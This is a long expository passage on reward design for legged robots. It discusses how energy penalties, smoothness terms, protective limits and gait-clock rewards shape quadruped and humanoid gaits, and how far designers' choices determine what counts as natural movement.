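$$\text{cost of transport}=\frac{P}{mgv}$$

A 12-kilogram robot that uses 120 watts at 1 meter per second has a cost of transport of 120 / (12 × 9.81 × 1), or about 1.02. Moving it one meter takes about as much energy as lifting it one meter. Cost of transport has no unit, but values from different papers are not always comparable because $P$ can be any of the three kinds of power.

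### Energy and gait in animals

The best-known evidence that animals move in ways that save energy is a 1981 study of horses by Donald Hoyt and Richard Taylor. Taylor (1985) recalls its main findings in *Force Development During Sustained Locomotion*. In each gait, there was one speed at which a horse used the least energy to cover a given distance, and it used more at slower or faster speeds. Horses left to themselves chose speeds near these most efficient ones. The minimum energy needed to cover a given distance was the same for the walk, the trot and the gallop. A horse that speeds up past the efficient range of one gait can therefore save energy by changing to the next.

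Horses can't try out every conceivable gait, but a computer can. In *Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running*, Srinivasan and Ruina (2006) reduced a person to a point mass on two weightless legs that can lengthen and shorten. They then searched for the periodic motion with the lowest cost of transport, counting only positive work:

$$C=\frac{1}{mgd}\int_0^{t_{\text{step}}}\max\big(F\,\dot l,\;0\big)\,dt$$

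Here $F$ is the force along the leg, $l$ is the length of the leg and $d$ is the length of a step. The search converged on a walk at low speeds, in which the body vaults over a straight leg, and on a run at high speeds. *Optimizing Walking and Running*, a short commentary on the study, explains that both gaits confine the work to brief pushes. The rest of the step needs no work, because the body is either swinging over a leg of fixed length or in the air. A smooth, level walk, by contrast, needs work the whole time the foot is on the ground.

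The model matches people fairly well. People switch from walking to running near the speed at which walking stops being the gait that takes the least energy in the model. But at intermediate speeds the search found a third gait, a run with a stretch of walking inside each step, which people seem to use little.

The search for a minimum-energy gait also needed further constraints. Without them, the walker can use almost no energy by growing its legs until it moves like a giant spoked wheel, by shrinking its steps toward zero, since swinging a weightless leg takes no energy, or by standing on one leg almost forever. Srinivasan and Ruina ruled these out by fixing the leg length, step length and speed. Unlike leg length, which is a property of the body, speed depends on what the walker is trying to do, and minimizing energy does not determine it.

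### Walk, trot and bounce from three terms

Fu and colleagues applied the same idea to the Unitree A1, the 12-kilogram robot that SayTap also used. Their reward has three terms, for moving forward, saving energy and staying up:

$$r=\underbrace{-20\,\lvert v_x-\hat v_x\rvert-v_y^2-\omega_z^2}_{\text{forward}}\;\underbrace{-\,0.04\sum_{j=1}^{12}\tau_j\dot q_j}_{\text{energy}}\;+\;\underbrace{20\,\hat v_x}_{\text{survival}}$$

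The symbols for speed and turning are the same as in the SayTap reward, and a hat again marks the target. The robot receives a constant survival bonus at every step until the episode ends.

A robot that stands still misses its target speed by $\hat v_x$ and loses $20\,\hat v_x$. The survival bonus exactly offsets this loss, so standing still scores zero at every target speed. Without the bonus, the reward would almost always be negative, and the robot could score higher by falling over early. The ratio of 20 to 0.04 makes one meter per second of speed error count as much as 500 watts, so missing the target by a tenth of a meter per second is worthwhile only if it saves more than 50 watts.

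The team trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, using the same constants and gently uneven ground. Each run took about a day on one graphics card. A different gait appeared at each speed: a walk, in which the feet land one at a time; a trot, in which diagonal pairs of feet land together; and a bounce, in which all four feet land at about the same time and the robot spends about half of each cycle in the air. The policies produced the same footfall patterns on the real robot without further training.

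| | 0.375 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | Walk | Trot | Bounce |
| Energy per meter, learned policy | 30.7 | 41.2 | 90.7 |
| Energy per meter, model-based controller | 87.0 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Froude number, robot | 0.059 | 0.316 | 1.110 |
| Froude number, sheep | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Froude number, horses | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Froude number, dogs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.73 |

The model-based controller plans the forces on the feet from a simplified model of the robot's physics, and a person supplies the footfall pattern. The learned policies used 65 percent less energy than this controller when walking, 47 percent less when trotting and only 3 percent less when bouncing. But the controller does not minimize energy, so these savings are little evidence of whether the policies learned the right gait for each speed. A better test was to run the controller with each of the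 three footfall patterns over a range of speeds. Walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting at medium speeds and bouncing at the highest speeds, which agrees with what the policies learned.

The Froude number, $v^2/(gh)$ where $h$ is hip height, is useful for comparing animals of different sizes because animals of similar shape tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The table compares the robot's Froude numbers with those at which animals change gait, and the sheep's are the closest. The match is less impressive than it looks because the Froude number depends only on speed and hip height, and the team chose both the robot and the target speeds. The robot learned only which gait to use at each speed. The close match at the top speed is also partly luck, since the real robot ran at 1.714 meters per second instead of the intended 1.5, which would have given a Froude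 number of about 0.85.

When Fu and colleagues then removed the energy term, the simulated robot tapped its feet on the ground very rapidly at all three speeds, and one of the policies fell after four seconds. Such tapping could burn out real motors. The term therefore has a large effect by the removal test from the previous section. When the term was included, several other quantities that designers often penalize separately also fell during training, including torque, foot slip and joint speed.

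The uneven ground mattered as much as the energy term. All ten policies that the team trained with that term on perfectly flat ground developed unnatural, unstable gaits.

A single policy for all speeds also failed. It learned to walk and trot but not to bounce, and it trotted at high speeds, where trotting wastes energy. The team instead trained the three separate policies first, then had a new network imitate them before it learned the speeds in between. That network used all three gaits, so the single policy had failed because the gaits were hard to find, not because one network couldn't represent them.

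### Other robots and other energy rewards

Liang and colleagues tried to get a single policy to change gait without imitation. They found Fu and colleagues' reward unstable across speeds and blamed its scale, since a weight on power that suits one speed is too strong or too weak at another. Their own term uses energy per distance:

$$R_{\text{en}}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_j\lvert\tau_j\rvert\,\lvert\dot q_j\rvert}{1000\,\lvert v_x\rvert+500\,\lvert\omega_z\rvert}\right)$$

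When the robot walks straight ahead, the energy term depends only on the joules it uses per meter. Cutting them from 200 to 100 raises the term from 0.82 to 0.90. Under one policy, the Unitree Go1, a robot similar to the A1, walked at low speeds and trotted from about 1.1 meters per second. Above 1.7 meters per second, all four feet briefly left the ground as it trotted. With the energy weight at zero, the robot bounced at every speed. With the weight at 1.5 instead of 1, it stopped moving when the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 meters per second.

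In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough removal test. They trained the Unitree Go2 on stairs, slopes and rubble, rewarding it for following commands and penalizing absolute power, with no reward terms for gait. Limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities were not part of the reward, but exceeding one could end an episode early. They trained twelve policies for most versions of the method.

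| Version | Cost of transport on flat ground | Terrain level reached | Steps that broke an operating limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.5% |
| Without the power penalty | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.9% |
| Without the operating limits | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |
| With added rules on foot timing | 0.43 | 2.65 | 0.9% |

The robot trotted with the power penalty but bounded without it, landing on its front and hind legs in turn. The penalty made the robot slightly worse at climbing in simulation but better in reality. On a course with two platforms and a ramp, the real robot succeeded in four of five attempts with the penalty and in none of five without it. Kordos and colleagues think this is because the bounding robot spent about a quarter of its time in the air, where a small delay in its motors could ruin a landing. A designer might therefore want an energy term even when saving energy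 is not a goal.

An energy penalty alone can't ensure that a robot moves sensibly. The policy trained without operating limits had the same power penalty as the full method, but it exploited flaws in the simulator and had the highest cost of transport.

*ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the energy term in the reward with a limit on energy use. For a 70-centimeter humanoid called BRUCE, walking at 0.1 meters per second, the limit was 2.5 watts averaged over an episode. The training algorithm penalizes energy use more heavily while the robot is over the limit and less heavily otherwise. On the real robot, the resulting policy used 1.7 watts, compared with 3.9 for a policy with an ordinary energy penalty and 9.1 for a model-based controller. The team tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules per episode and chose 60 as the best compromise between low energy use and stability.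 The limit is still a human choice, but it is much easier to understand than a reward weight of 0.04.

Other work changes what the energy term acts on. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026) use one policy to move the joints and a slower one to choose the gait with the lowest cost of transport. They split the work because a single policy has to learn gait, movement and energy efficiency together, which makes the result highly sensitive to the reward. In *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) reward a robot for absorbing impacts passively, as animals do, and report that this improves energy efficiency by up to 32 percent.

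### The argument from physics

One could argue from these results that a natural gait needs no human preference, and each step of the argument is partly true. The reasoning is that animals move in whatever way uses the least energy, that a robot built like an animal will find the same gaits if it also minimizes energy, and that energy is a matter of physics.

By 1985, even Taylor, who had helped make the case that animals choose gaits to save energy, thought that muscle stress determined when they change gait. When a dog goes from a fast trot to a slow gallop, the peak force on the ground drops from 2.5 times its body weight to 1.5 times, although the dog is moving faster. *DeepTransition* (Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2023) reviews later evidence against the energy explanation. Farley and Taylor found that horses start to gallop at a speed where trotting would still use less energy,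 and some studies of people also don't fit the energy explanation. Granatosky, Bryce and colleagues (2018) studied nine species in *Inter-stride variability triggers gait transitions in mammals and birds* and found that uneven strides predict a change of gait better than energy use does. Saving energy seems to be one of several things that shape an animal's gait, along with avoiding injury and staying upright.

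Hoyt and Taylor measured the metabolic energy a horse gets from food, whereas these rewards penalize mechanical work at the robot's joints. The two can differ widely. By Taylor's figures, a 10-gram animal changing from a trot to a gallop uses about 32 watts of metabolic power for every watt of mechanical power, while a 100-kilogram animal uses about 0.6. The ratio can fall below one because tendons store energy and return it. The A1 has no tendons, and if it moves like a sheep, it does so by minimizing a different kind of energy.

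Whether a robot trained to minimize energy learns an animal's gaits depends on the experiment. At 1.5 meters per second, Fu and colleagues' robot bounced, while those of Liang and colleagues and Kordos and colleagues trotted. All three robots come from one manufacturer and have the same general build, but the teams used different simulators, terrain and definitions of energy, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Kordos and colleagues' robot trotted even at low speeds, where the other two teams' robots walked. Kordos and colleagues suspect this happened because they penalized energy per second instead of per meter. At any given speed, the two penalties rank gaits in the same order, so if they are right, the gait depended on how heavily the reward weighted energy, not on which gait used the least energy.

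The gait that uses the least energy on a robot may not be the one an animal would use. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the energy use of four fixed gaits on a quadruped robot. Trotting used the least energy at 0.5 and 1 meter per second. Pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together, used the least at 1.5 and 2 meters per second. Gazelles pronk occasionally, but horses and dogs gallop to go faster.

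Designers must also decide how much energy use matters, because physics doesn't determine it. A robot uses the least energy when it doesn't move, so every energy term has to be weighted against something else. Shafiee and colleagues trained a robot to cross gaps with 27 combinations of low, medium and high weights on avoiding falls, saving energy and limiting impact forces. Every policy with the high weight on energy stood still. The policy that crossed every gap had a high weight on avoiding falls and low weights on the other two. In a related experiment, the robot changed from a trot to a pronk as it reached the gaps, which kept it from falling in but raised its cost of transport, a measure of energy use, from 0.84 to 0.93.

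An energy penalty encodes a judgment about how much saving energy is worth, and the experiments show that this judgment affects how the robot moves. The penalty need not encode any opinion about trotting, because physics can turn a preference for saving energy into a style of movement that nobody asked for. A designer who found trotting ugly but wanted a long battery life could write the same formula and get the same trot.

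### What the designers still chose

Fu and colleagues did want a particular style, however. They set out to explain natural gaits, and several of their choices outside the energy term helped produce those gaits.

The choice of terrain is the clearest example of human judgment here. On flat ground, minimizing energy produced unnatural gaits in all ten runs, so the energy term alone does not lead to a natural gait, at least with this training method. The team also chose how rough to make the ground, although adding bumps can be defended as realistic, since animals do not live on perfectly flat ground either. When they made the ground rougher and varied friction and load more widely, they got an irregular walk instead of a regular gait.

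The team also limited posture. An episode ended if the robot's height fell below 28 centimeters, or if it rolled more than 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) or pitched more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The policy could move each joint's target only a limited distance from the standing pose. These rules made crawling impossible, however little energy it might have used. The pitch limit may also have discouraged a true gallop, in which the body rocks back and forth. The team tested the method without the energy term and without the uneven ground, but reports no test without the posture limits.

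Kordos and colleagues set out to remove every preference about gait, but they kept a similar rule. Their operating limits cover torque, joint speed and tilt, with tilt limited to 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. A torque limit protects a motor, but it's less obvious what damage a slightly larger tilt would cause.

The choice of target speeds also mattered, because each of the three speeds produced a different gait. The team raised the survival bonus with the target speed so that the same constants would work at all three. If they had chosen only speeds between 0.8 and 1 meter per second, they would probably have seen only trotting.

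Finally, people decided what counted as success. Fu and colleagues describe the bounce as similar to a gallop, and their comparison with animals groups cantering and galloping together. Yet a galloping horse sets its feet down one after another, while the robot landed on all four at about the same time. The robot did gallop for the first few seconds of a run before it settled into bouncing. An observer less inclined to see a resemblance might have reported that only two of the three gaits matched those of animals.

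A walk that saves energy can still look unnatural, as Huang and colleagues found with their humanoid, BRUCE. Under the energy limit, it walked with straighter, more humanlike knees than under a policy trained on the same rewards with an ordinary energy penalty. It did not learn to roll from heel to toe, but the team accepted this, arguing that the movement would take extra effort with BRUCE's feet. When energy was the only limit, however, the walk looked unnatural, so they added a second limit that requires the left and right legs to mirror each other and kept it in the final method.

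## Smoothness and protection of the machine

Designers often penalize sudden changes in a robot's commands or movements because abrupt commands can overheat motors and wear out gears, and because jerky motion looks wrong to people. The same formula serves both purposes, so readers can seldom tell from it which one the designer had in mind.

### Measuring smoothness

If $a_t$ is the list of target angles that the policy outputs at time step $t$, and $q$ the list of actual joint angles, the common measures of smoothness are these:

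| Measure | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| First difference, or action rate | $a_t-a_{t-1}$ | How far the command moves in one step |
| Second difference | $a_t-2a_{t-1}+a_{t-2}$ | How much that movement changes from one step to the next |
| Joint acceleration | $\ddot q$ | How quickly the joint's actual speed changes |
| Jerk | $\dddot q$ | How quickly the acceleration changes |

A reward function typically squares the chosen measure and adds up the squares over all joints.

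If a knee's target moves steadily from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 radians, the squared first difference is 0.01 at every step and the second difference is zero. If the target flickers between 0 and 0.1 instead, the squared first difference is still 0.01, but the squared second difference is 0.04. A designer who penalizes only the first difference therefore penalizes a steady sweep and a flicker equally.

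How smoothly a robot moves does not determine how much energy it uses. A robot holding a deep crouch heats its motors but scores perfectly on all four measures. A robot standing upright with flickering commands may use almost no mechanical power because friction keeps its joints nearly still. Its gear teeth can still knock together each time the torque reverses.

### The standard quadruped reward

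Many quadruped rewards derive from *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021). In less than 20 minutes, they trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. They released their code as legged gym, on which SayTap's design is based.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, describe this reward as having 13 style terms. The reward in the 2021 paper has only nine terms, two for following commands and seven others. The longer list probably comes from the released code, since several of its weights match those in SayTap.

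The longer list also contains errors. With the formulas and weights as printed, a robot would earn reward for pushing its joints past their limits and lose reward for light footfalls but not for heavy ones. Somebody probably swapped "min" and "max". Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, part of a public library for training robots in simulation, penalizes only the amount by which a joint or a force exceeds its limit. It also squares speeds, torques and accelerations, as Rudin and colleagues do, whereas the longer list mostly uses plain magnitudes. The table below uses the corrected formulas. Neither team gives a separate purpose for every term, so the last column is an interpretation.

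| Term | Formula | Weight | Likely main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed of the body | $v_z^2$ | −2 | Simulator errors |
| Speed of roll and pitch | $\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2$ | −0.05 | Simulator errors |
| Tilt of the body | $g_x^2+g_y^2$ | −0.01 | Looks |
| Torque | $\sum_j\tau_j^2$ | −0.00001 | Motors |
| Joint acceleration | $\sum_j\ddot q_j^2$ | −0.00000025 | Gears |
| Action change | $\sum_j(a_{t,j}-a_{t-1,j})^2$ | −0.01 | Simulator errors and gears |
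| Collisions | Number of parts other than feet in contact | −1 | Body and legs of the machine |
| Termination | 1 if the episode ends in failure | −0.5 | The machine and the task |
| Lower joint limits | $\sum_j\max(q_j^{\min}-q_j,0)$ | −10 | Joints and gears |
| Upper joint limits | $\sum_j\max(q_j-q_j^{\max},0)$ | −10 | Joints and gears |
| Torque limits | $\sum_j\max(\lvert\tau_j\rvert-\tau_j^{\max},0)$ | −0.0002 | Simulator errors |
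| Long steps | Time each swinging foot spends in the air | +1 | Looks |
| Large contact forces | $\sum_i\max(F_i-F_{\max},0)$ | −1 | Gears and sensors |

$g_x$ and $g_y$ are the components of gravity along the body's length and width. Both are zero when the body is level.

The torque penalty is the clearest example of a reward term meant to protect the motors. When Rudin and colleagues moved from ANYmal to the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, the only reward change they mention is a lower torque penalty.

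How much a penalty on contact forces protects a robot depends on the robot's design. Ha and colleagues explain that hard impacts could damage the gearboxes and force sensors of some earlier legged robots, while newer motors with low gear ratios absorb impacts better. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Berkeley Humanoid*, recorded 38 falls by their 16-kilogram two-legged robot. Loose screws and glue caused two failures, and the team reports no other damage. A designer working with that robot has less reason to penalize heavy footfalls or collisions.

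A robot's joint limits can reflect design choices as well as mechanical constraints. Liao and colleagues gave their robot's joints roughly the limits of human ones, partly to protect the hardware and partly so that the robot could imitate human movement. A penalty for exceeding such limits would protect the machine and also keep its movements within a human range.

The torque-limit term mostly discourages a policy from relying on motors at full strength, where simulators can be inaccurate. Liao and colleagues say they still need to measure how their motors behave near maximum torque. The term probably does little to protect the motor, which can't exceed its maximum anyway. The penalty on action change also helps with simulator errors, because a policy that reverses its commands every few hundredths of a second depends on motors responding exactly on time.

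Penalties on vertical speed, roll and pitch are harder to classify. SayTap labels them "sim-to-real", but Rudin and colleagues group them with the terms for following commands, since a robot told to walk forward should not be moving in other directions.

Rudin and colleagues reward long steps because this "results in a more visually appealing behavior". More surprisingly, they give a similar reason for penalizing torque, joint acceleration, action change and collisions, which is to create "a smoother, more natural motion". An engineer could easily defend these penalties as protection for the machine. The team may well have had both reasons, but they wrote down only the one about how the robot moves.

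The team also judged the results by eye. The trained robot always trotted, but it sometimes dragged a leg or carried its body "unreasonably high or low". They adjusted the weights until the robot met their requirements.

### Which terms remain in 2026

In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back to keep walking and reaching after a leg motor fails. Their walking reward still contains much of the older list. In the table, a dash means that a list lacks that term.

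| Term | 2021 paper | 13-term list | *FT-WBC*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertical speed | −4 | −2 | −0.02 |
| Speed of roll and pitch | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.001 |
| Torque | −0.00002 | −0.00001 | −0.0001 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.001 | −0.00000025 | −0.00000025 |
| Action change | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Second difference of the targets | – | – | −0.1 |
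| Collisions | −0.001 | −1 | −5 |
| Tilt | – | −0.01 | −5, measured from a commanded posture |
| Joint and torque limits | – | −10 and −0.0002 | – |
| Long steps | 2 | 1 | – |

The weights on joint acceleration and action change are the same in the last two columns even though the robots and tasks differ, so they probably come from the same standard table. Zhong and colleagues also penalize the second difference, which they describe as jerk, but strictly it measures the acceleration of the target angle.

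The penalties on body movement are 50 to 100 times smaller in *FT-WBC* than in the 13-term list, and the robot aims for a commanded tilt instead of a level body. This makes sense because the robot has to lean to reach things with its arm. Terms for where the feet land and how high they lift replace the reward for long steps. The penalty on large contact forces remains, but its printed weight is +4, which would reward heavy footfalls and is probably another misprint.

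The weight on collisions differs a thousandfold between the first two columns. A weight of −1, which SayTap also uses, heavily penalizes even a brush of the calf, while a weight of −0.001 hardly penalizes it. With a weight of −0.01 on action change, the penalty is only 0.03 when all 12 commands change by 0.5 in one step. A penalty that small can still affect training, because many policies follow the commanded speed about equally well and differ mainly in such details.

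### Adding and removing smoothness penalties

A policy trained with no style terms moves by vibrating its legs, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness penalties. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower comparison between two policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid, each trained in simulation with three random seeds. One policy had a penalty on the first difference only, and the other had penalties on both the first and second differences.

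| | First difference only | First and second differences |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate, legs and waist | 11.99 | 5.92 |
| Action rate, arms | 4.57 | 1.72 |
| Joint acceleration, legs and waist | 44.61 | 16.82 |
| Energy, legs and waist | 16.77 | 6.87 |

The penalties target the action rate directly, so a lower rate is expected. The drop of about 60 percent in energy use is better evidence, because neither penalty includes energy. Lower acceleration probably also reduces wear, although the comparison didn't measure wear.

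Panchal and colleagues' own method replaces smoothness rewards with limits on action rate, acceleration, torque and joint speed. As the robot nears a limit, training assigns a higher probability that the episode ends, in which case the robot would lose its future reward. With this method, the real robot's arms had an action rate 40 percent of that under smoothness rewards. People chose the limits, as they did the energy limit for the humanoid BRUCE. The arms may accelerate at up to 20 radians per second squared, compared with 600 for the legs. The team reasoned that a walking robot needs little arm movement for balance and that anything more is mostly oscillation. Someone who wanted the robot to gesture as it walked would have chosen a looser limit for the arms.

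Another approach makes the policy itself less sensitive to small changes in what it observes. *DAMP* (2026) adds this penalty to the training objective, outside the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GP}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_s\log\pi(a\mid s)\rVert^2\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_s$ measures how much the probability of choosing action $a$ shifts when the state $s$ changes slightly. If the penalty is small, similar situations lead to similar commands. In Panchal and colleagues' comparison, a method of this kind gave an action rate of 8.75 for the legs and waist, between the two figures in the table. A judgment about smoothness can therefore affect a robot even if the reward function has no smoothness term, so a reader who looks only at the reward may miss it.

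Smoothness penalties can also help an agent that has no hardware to protect. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) describes simulated agents learning to imitate given motions with a penalty on action change, weighted at 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The comparison scored them on imitation alone. The largest weight slowed learning but improved imitation, except on the backflip, which the agent failed to learn.

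A filter can also provide some of this smoothness. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) passes a two-legged robot's commands through a low-pass filter, which removes changes faster than about four cycles a second. When the researchers trained a jumping policy without the filter, the robot still jumped but jittered and earned a lower return. This is weaker evidence than the imitation result because the return includes rewards for smoothness. The researchers add that a heavier smoothness reward could replace the filter, but one that is too heavy may teach the robot to stand still.

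*Athena-WBC* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an 80-kilogram humanoid that imitates human motions. The robot could not learn some fast motions even when it practiced only those. The team separated penalties for physical feasibility, such as joint and torque limits, from penalties on effort and abrupt commands, which they call "conservative control preferences". When training a policy for the fast motions, they dropped the penalties on effort and abrupt commands and encouraged smoothness outside the reward instead. The complete method recovered more of the difficult motions than a strong baseline, though it also changed other parts of training. The word "preferences" seems right because, unlike a joint limit, a penalty on abrupt commands discourages some things that the robot's body can do.

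### Smooth movement in people

People move smoothly too, so a smoothness penalty might be a way of copying them. The best-known mathematical account is by Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan (1985), in *The Coordination of Arm Movements*. When people move a hand from one point to another, the path is roughly straight, and the hand's speed rises and falls in a bell-shaped curve. Flash and Hogan proposed that the movement minimizes the total squared jerk of the hand:

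$$C=\frac12\int_0^T\big(\dddot x^2+\dddot y^2\big)\,dt$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the hand's coordinates and $T$ is the duration of the movement. If the hand starts and ends at rest with no acceleration, there is exactly one solution:

$$x(t)=x_0+(x_T-x_0)\big(10s^3-15s^4+6s^5\big),\qquad s=t/T$$

and $y$ follows the same curve. A reach of 30 centimeters in 0.6 seconds has an average speed of 0.5 meters per second, and the formula predicts a peak of 0.94 halfway through.

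Robot rewards usually penalize something else, which changes the predicted motion. The table shows the smoothest reach by each of three standards, for a fixed distance and duration.

| Squared quantity to minimize | Speed during the reach | Peak speed divided by average |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Constant, with a sudden start and stop | 1 |
| Acceleration | A parabola | 1.5 |
| Jerk | A bell-shaped curve | 1.875 |

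A penalty on action change corresponds to the first row if the joints follow their targets closely, and a penalty on the second difference corresponds to the second row. A designer who wanted to copy human reaching would have written a different term, because neither penalty gives the human curve and both apply to joint angles, while Flash and Hogan's formula applies to the position of the hand.

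People and robots may instead both move smoothly because their muscles and motors are imperfect. Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert argued in 1998 that people move smoothly because stronger signals to the muscles are also noisier, so a smooth movement ends closer to its target. If they are right, the designer of a reward for smooth movement need not have had people in mind for the robot to resemble them.

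### An indestructible robot

A robot that couldn't break, trained in a perfect simulator to cross an empty warehouse that nobody visits, would not need penalties for reaching its torque limits or joint stops, because the simulator would reproduce both exactly. The designer also wouldn't need to protect its gears from acceleration or its calves from bumps. The designer would still want to keep the robot from falling, since a fall would stop it from getting across. Smoothness might still matter if it helped the robot learn, or if the robot had to carry a tray of glasses.

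If people came to watch the indestructible robot, the designer would restore some penalties for safety, because the robot could still hurt them. If the visitors stood behind thick glass, safety would no longer be a reason, and any term the designer restored without a benefit for learning or the task would be there for appearance. The reward for long steps would return first. Going by the reason Rudin and colleagues give for them, the penalties on torque, acceleration, action change and collisions would return too.

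## Terms for natural gait

The reward for long steps is one of a group of terms that specify how a robot should use its feet, arms and trunk. These terms govern how long a foot stays in the air, how many feet touch the ground at once, which way the toes point and how high the body is held. Designers often justify them as making the gait more natural, but they use "natural" to mean at least three different things.

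### Three meanings of "natural"

A robot's gait may be called natural because a person or an animal moves that way, because it takes little energy for the robot's own body, or because it is what an onlooker expects to see. The three senses more or less coincide for a trotting horse, but a robot's gait can be natural in one sense and not in another.

Hafner, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies*, compared all three on a simulated robot about the size of a toy poodle, with four motorized joints in its spine. The robot had a model-based controller, so the experiment had no reward function. The team compared four ways of moving the spine, one based on measurements of real dogs, with a locked spine. Then 49 people watched 18 videos, each showing three versions side by side, and picked the most and least natural.

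The spine movement taken from real dogs ranked last for naturalness and used the most energy. The locked spine used the least energy at every speed but ranked only third. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the dog data ranked low because it came from beagles, which are small. Viewers had nothing in the picture to judge the robot's size by and may have compared it with a large dog. Still, among the four moving spines, those that used less energy tended to look more natural when the robot trotted or turned. What people call natural may be close to what they like, since in 862 of 882 cases viewers most wanted to interact with the robot they had called most natural.

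A robot's gait can also look human while its joints do different amounts of work from a person's. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 people with the Unitree G1 humanoid at 28 speeds. The G1 ran its manufacturer's controller, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation. At most speeds its hip and knee angles closely followed the human ones. But it did much more work with its knees than people do and much less with its ankles, because people push off with theirs. At 0.5 meters per second, the imbalance in work between its left and right legs was about eleven times the human one. The robot has no tendons in its ankles, so a human push-off might not be efficient for it.

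"Natural" is even harder to define for a robot with six legs. In *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted a six-legged robot to use a tripod gait, in which the legs move in two groups of three. They call this gait natural, and insects use it. Without extra reward terms, the robot often neglected two of its legs during training. If it moves well on four legs, that may be a sensible way to use its body, but it does not look like an insect. The team added terms for the timing, placement and height of the feet, and gave each timing term four times the weight of the term for following the commanded speed.

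### What simple rewards produced

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, showed how simulated bodies move when the reward has no gait terms. They worked at DeepMind, and their aim was to get complex movement from a simple reward by making the surroundings varied. The reward for their humanoid was

$$r=\min(v_x,v_{\max})-0.005\,(v_x^2+v_y^2)-0.05\,y^2-0.02\,\lVert u\rVert^2+0.02$$

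where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds, $y$ is the distance from the center of the track and $u$ is the list of motor commands. The cap $v_{\max}$ was usually 4 meters per second, and the final 0.02 is a bonus for each step without a fall. The courses had hurdles, gaps and walls, and the bodies learned to jump, climb and turn although no term mentions any of this.

Heess and colleagues report "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits" for the humanoid, which differed a good deal between runs with the same settings and different random seeds. Some of the odd gaits also scored worse, which suggests that training had got stuck. Others scored as well as the rest, so the reward did not favor one over another. Gaits varied much less for a four-legged body and a two-legged one confined to a plane, both of which had far fewer joints.

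The training still included some preferences about posture. In one version, the humanoid's episode ended when its head came within 0.9 meters of its feet, and in another when its head came within 1.1 meters of the ground, which ruled out crawling. The team also judged the results by eye, and for each terrain they found several agents that performed well and had "visually pleasing gaits".

### Rewards with a clock

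In *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020) wanted a reward specific enough to produce a chosen gait every time, but looser than a recording that the robot must copy. Their robot was Cassie, which has two legs and no arms. They started from the fact that in any gait each foot alternates between swing, in the air, and stance, on the ground. The foot should have no force on it during swing and should not move during stance.

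The reward uses a clock $\phi$ that runs from 0 to 1 and starts again:

$$r_{\text{gait}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\{\text{left},\,\text{right}\}}\Big[C_F(\phi+\theta_i)\big(1-e^{-\lVert F_i\rVert^2/100}\big)+C_v(\phi+\theta_i)\big(1-e^{-2\lVert v_i\rVert^2}\big)\Big]$$

Here $F_i$ is the force on foot $i$ and $v_i$ is its velocity. The coefficient $C_F$ is −1 during swing and 0 during stance, while $C_v$ is 0 during swing and −1 during stance. If force is measured in newtons, a swinging foot that presses on the ground with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two kilograms, incurs 98 percent of the maximum penalty. The coefficients change gradually between phases because Siekmann and colleagues found that this made learning more stable.

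The offsets $\theta_i$ determine the gait. If both feet have the same offset, the robot hops. If they are half a cycle apart, it walks or runs, depending on how much of the cycle each foot spends in the air. Offsets in between produce a gallop. Skipping requires two swings and two stances per cycle. The policy receives the clock as an input because its other inputs don't indicate which phase is currently rewarded.

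In the version that covers several gaits, a foot completely out of phase lowers the reward by up to 0.4 per time step, while a completely wrong forward speed lowers it by at most 0.3. Keeping the chosen rhythm therefore counts for at least as much as moving at the speed the user wants.

The clock alone did not always produce the intended gait. A single policy trained on the whole range of gaits often stuttered instead of hopping with its feet together, although a policy trained only to hop did not stutter. The team added a penalty for feet that are far apart during a hop, and another for fidgeting or uneven feet when the command is to stand.

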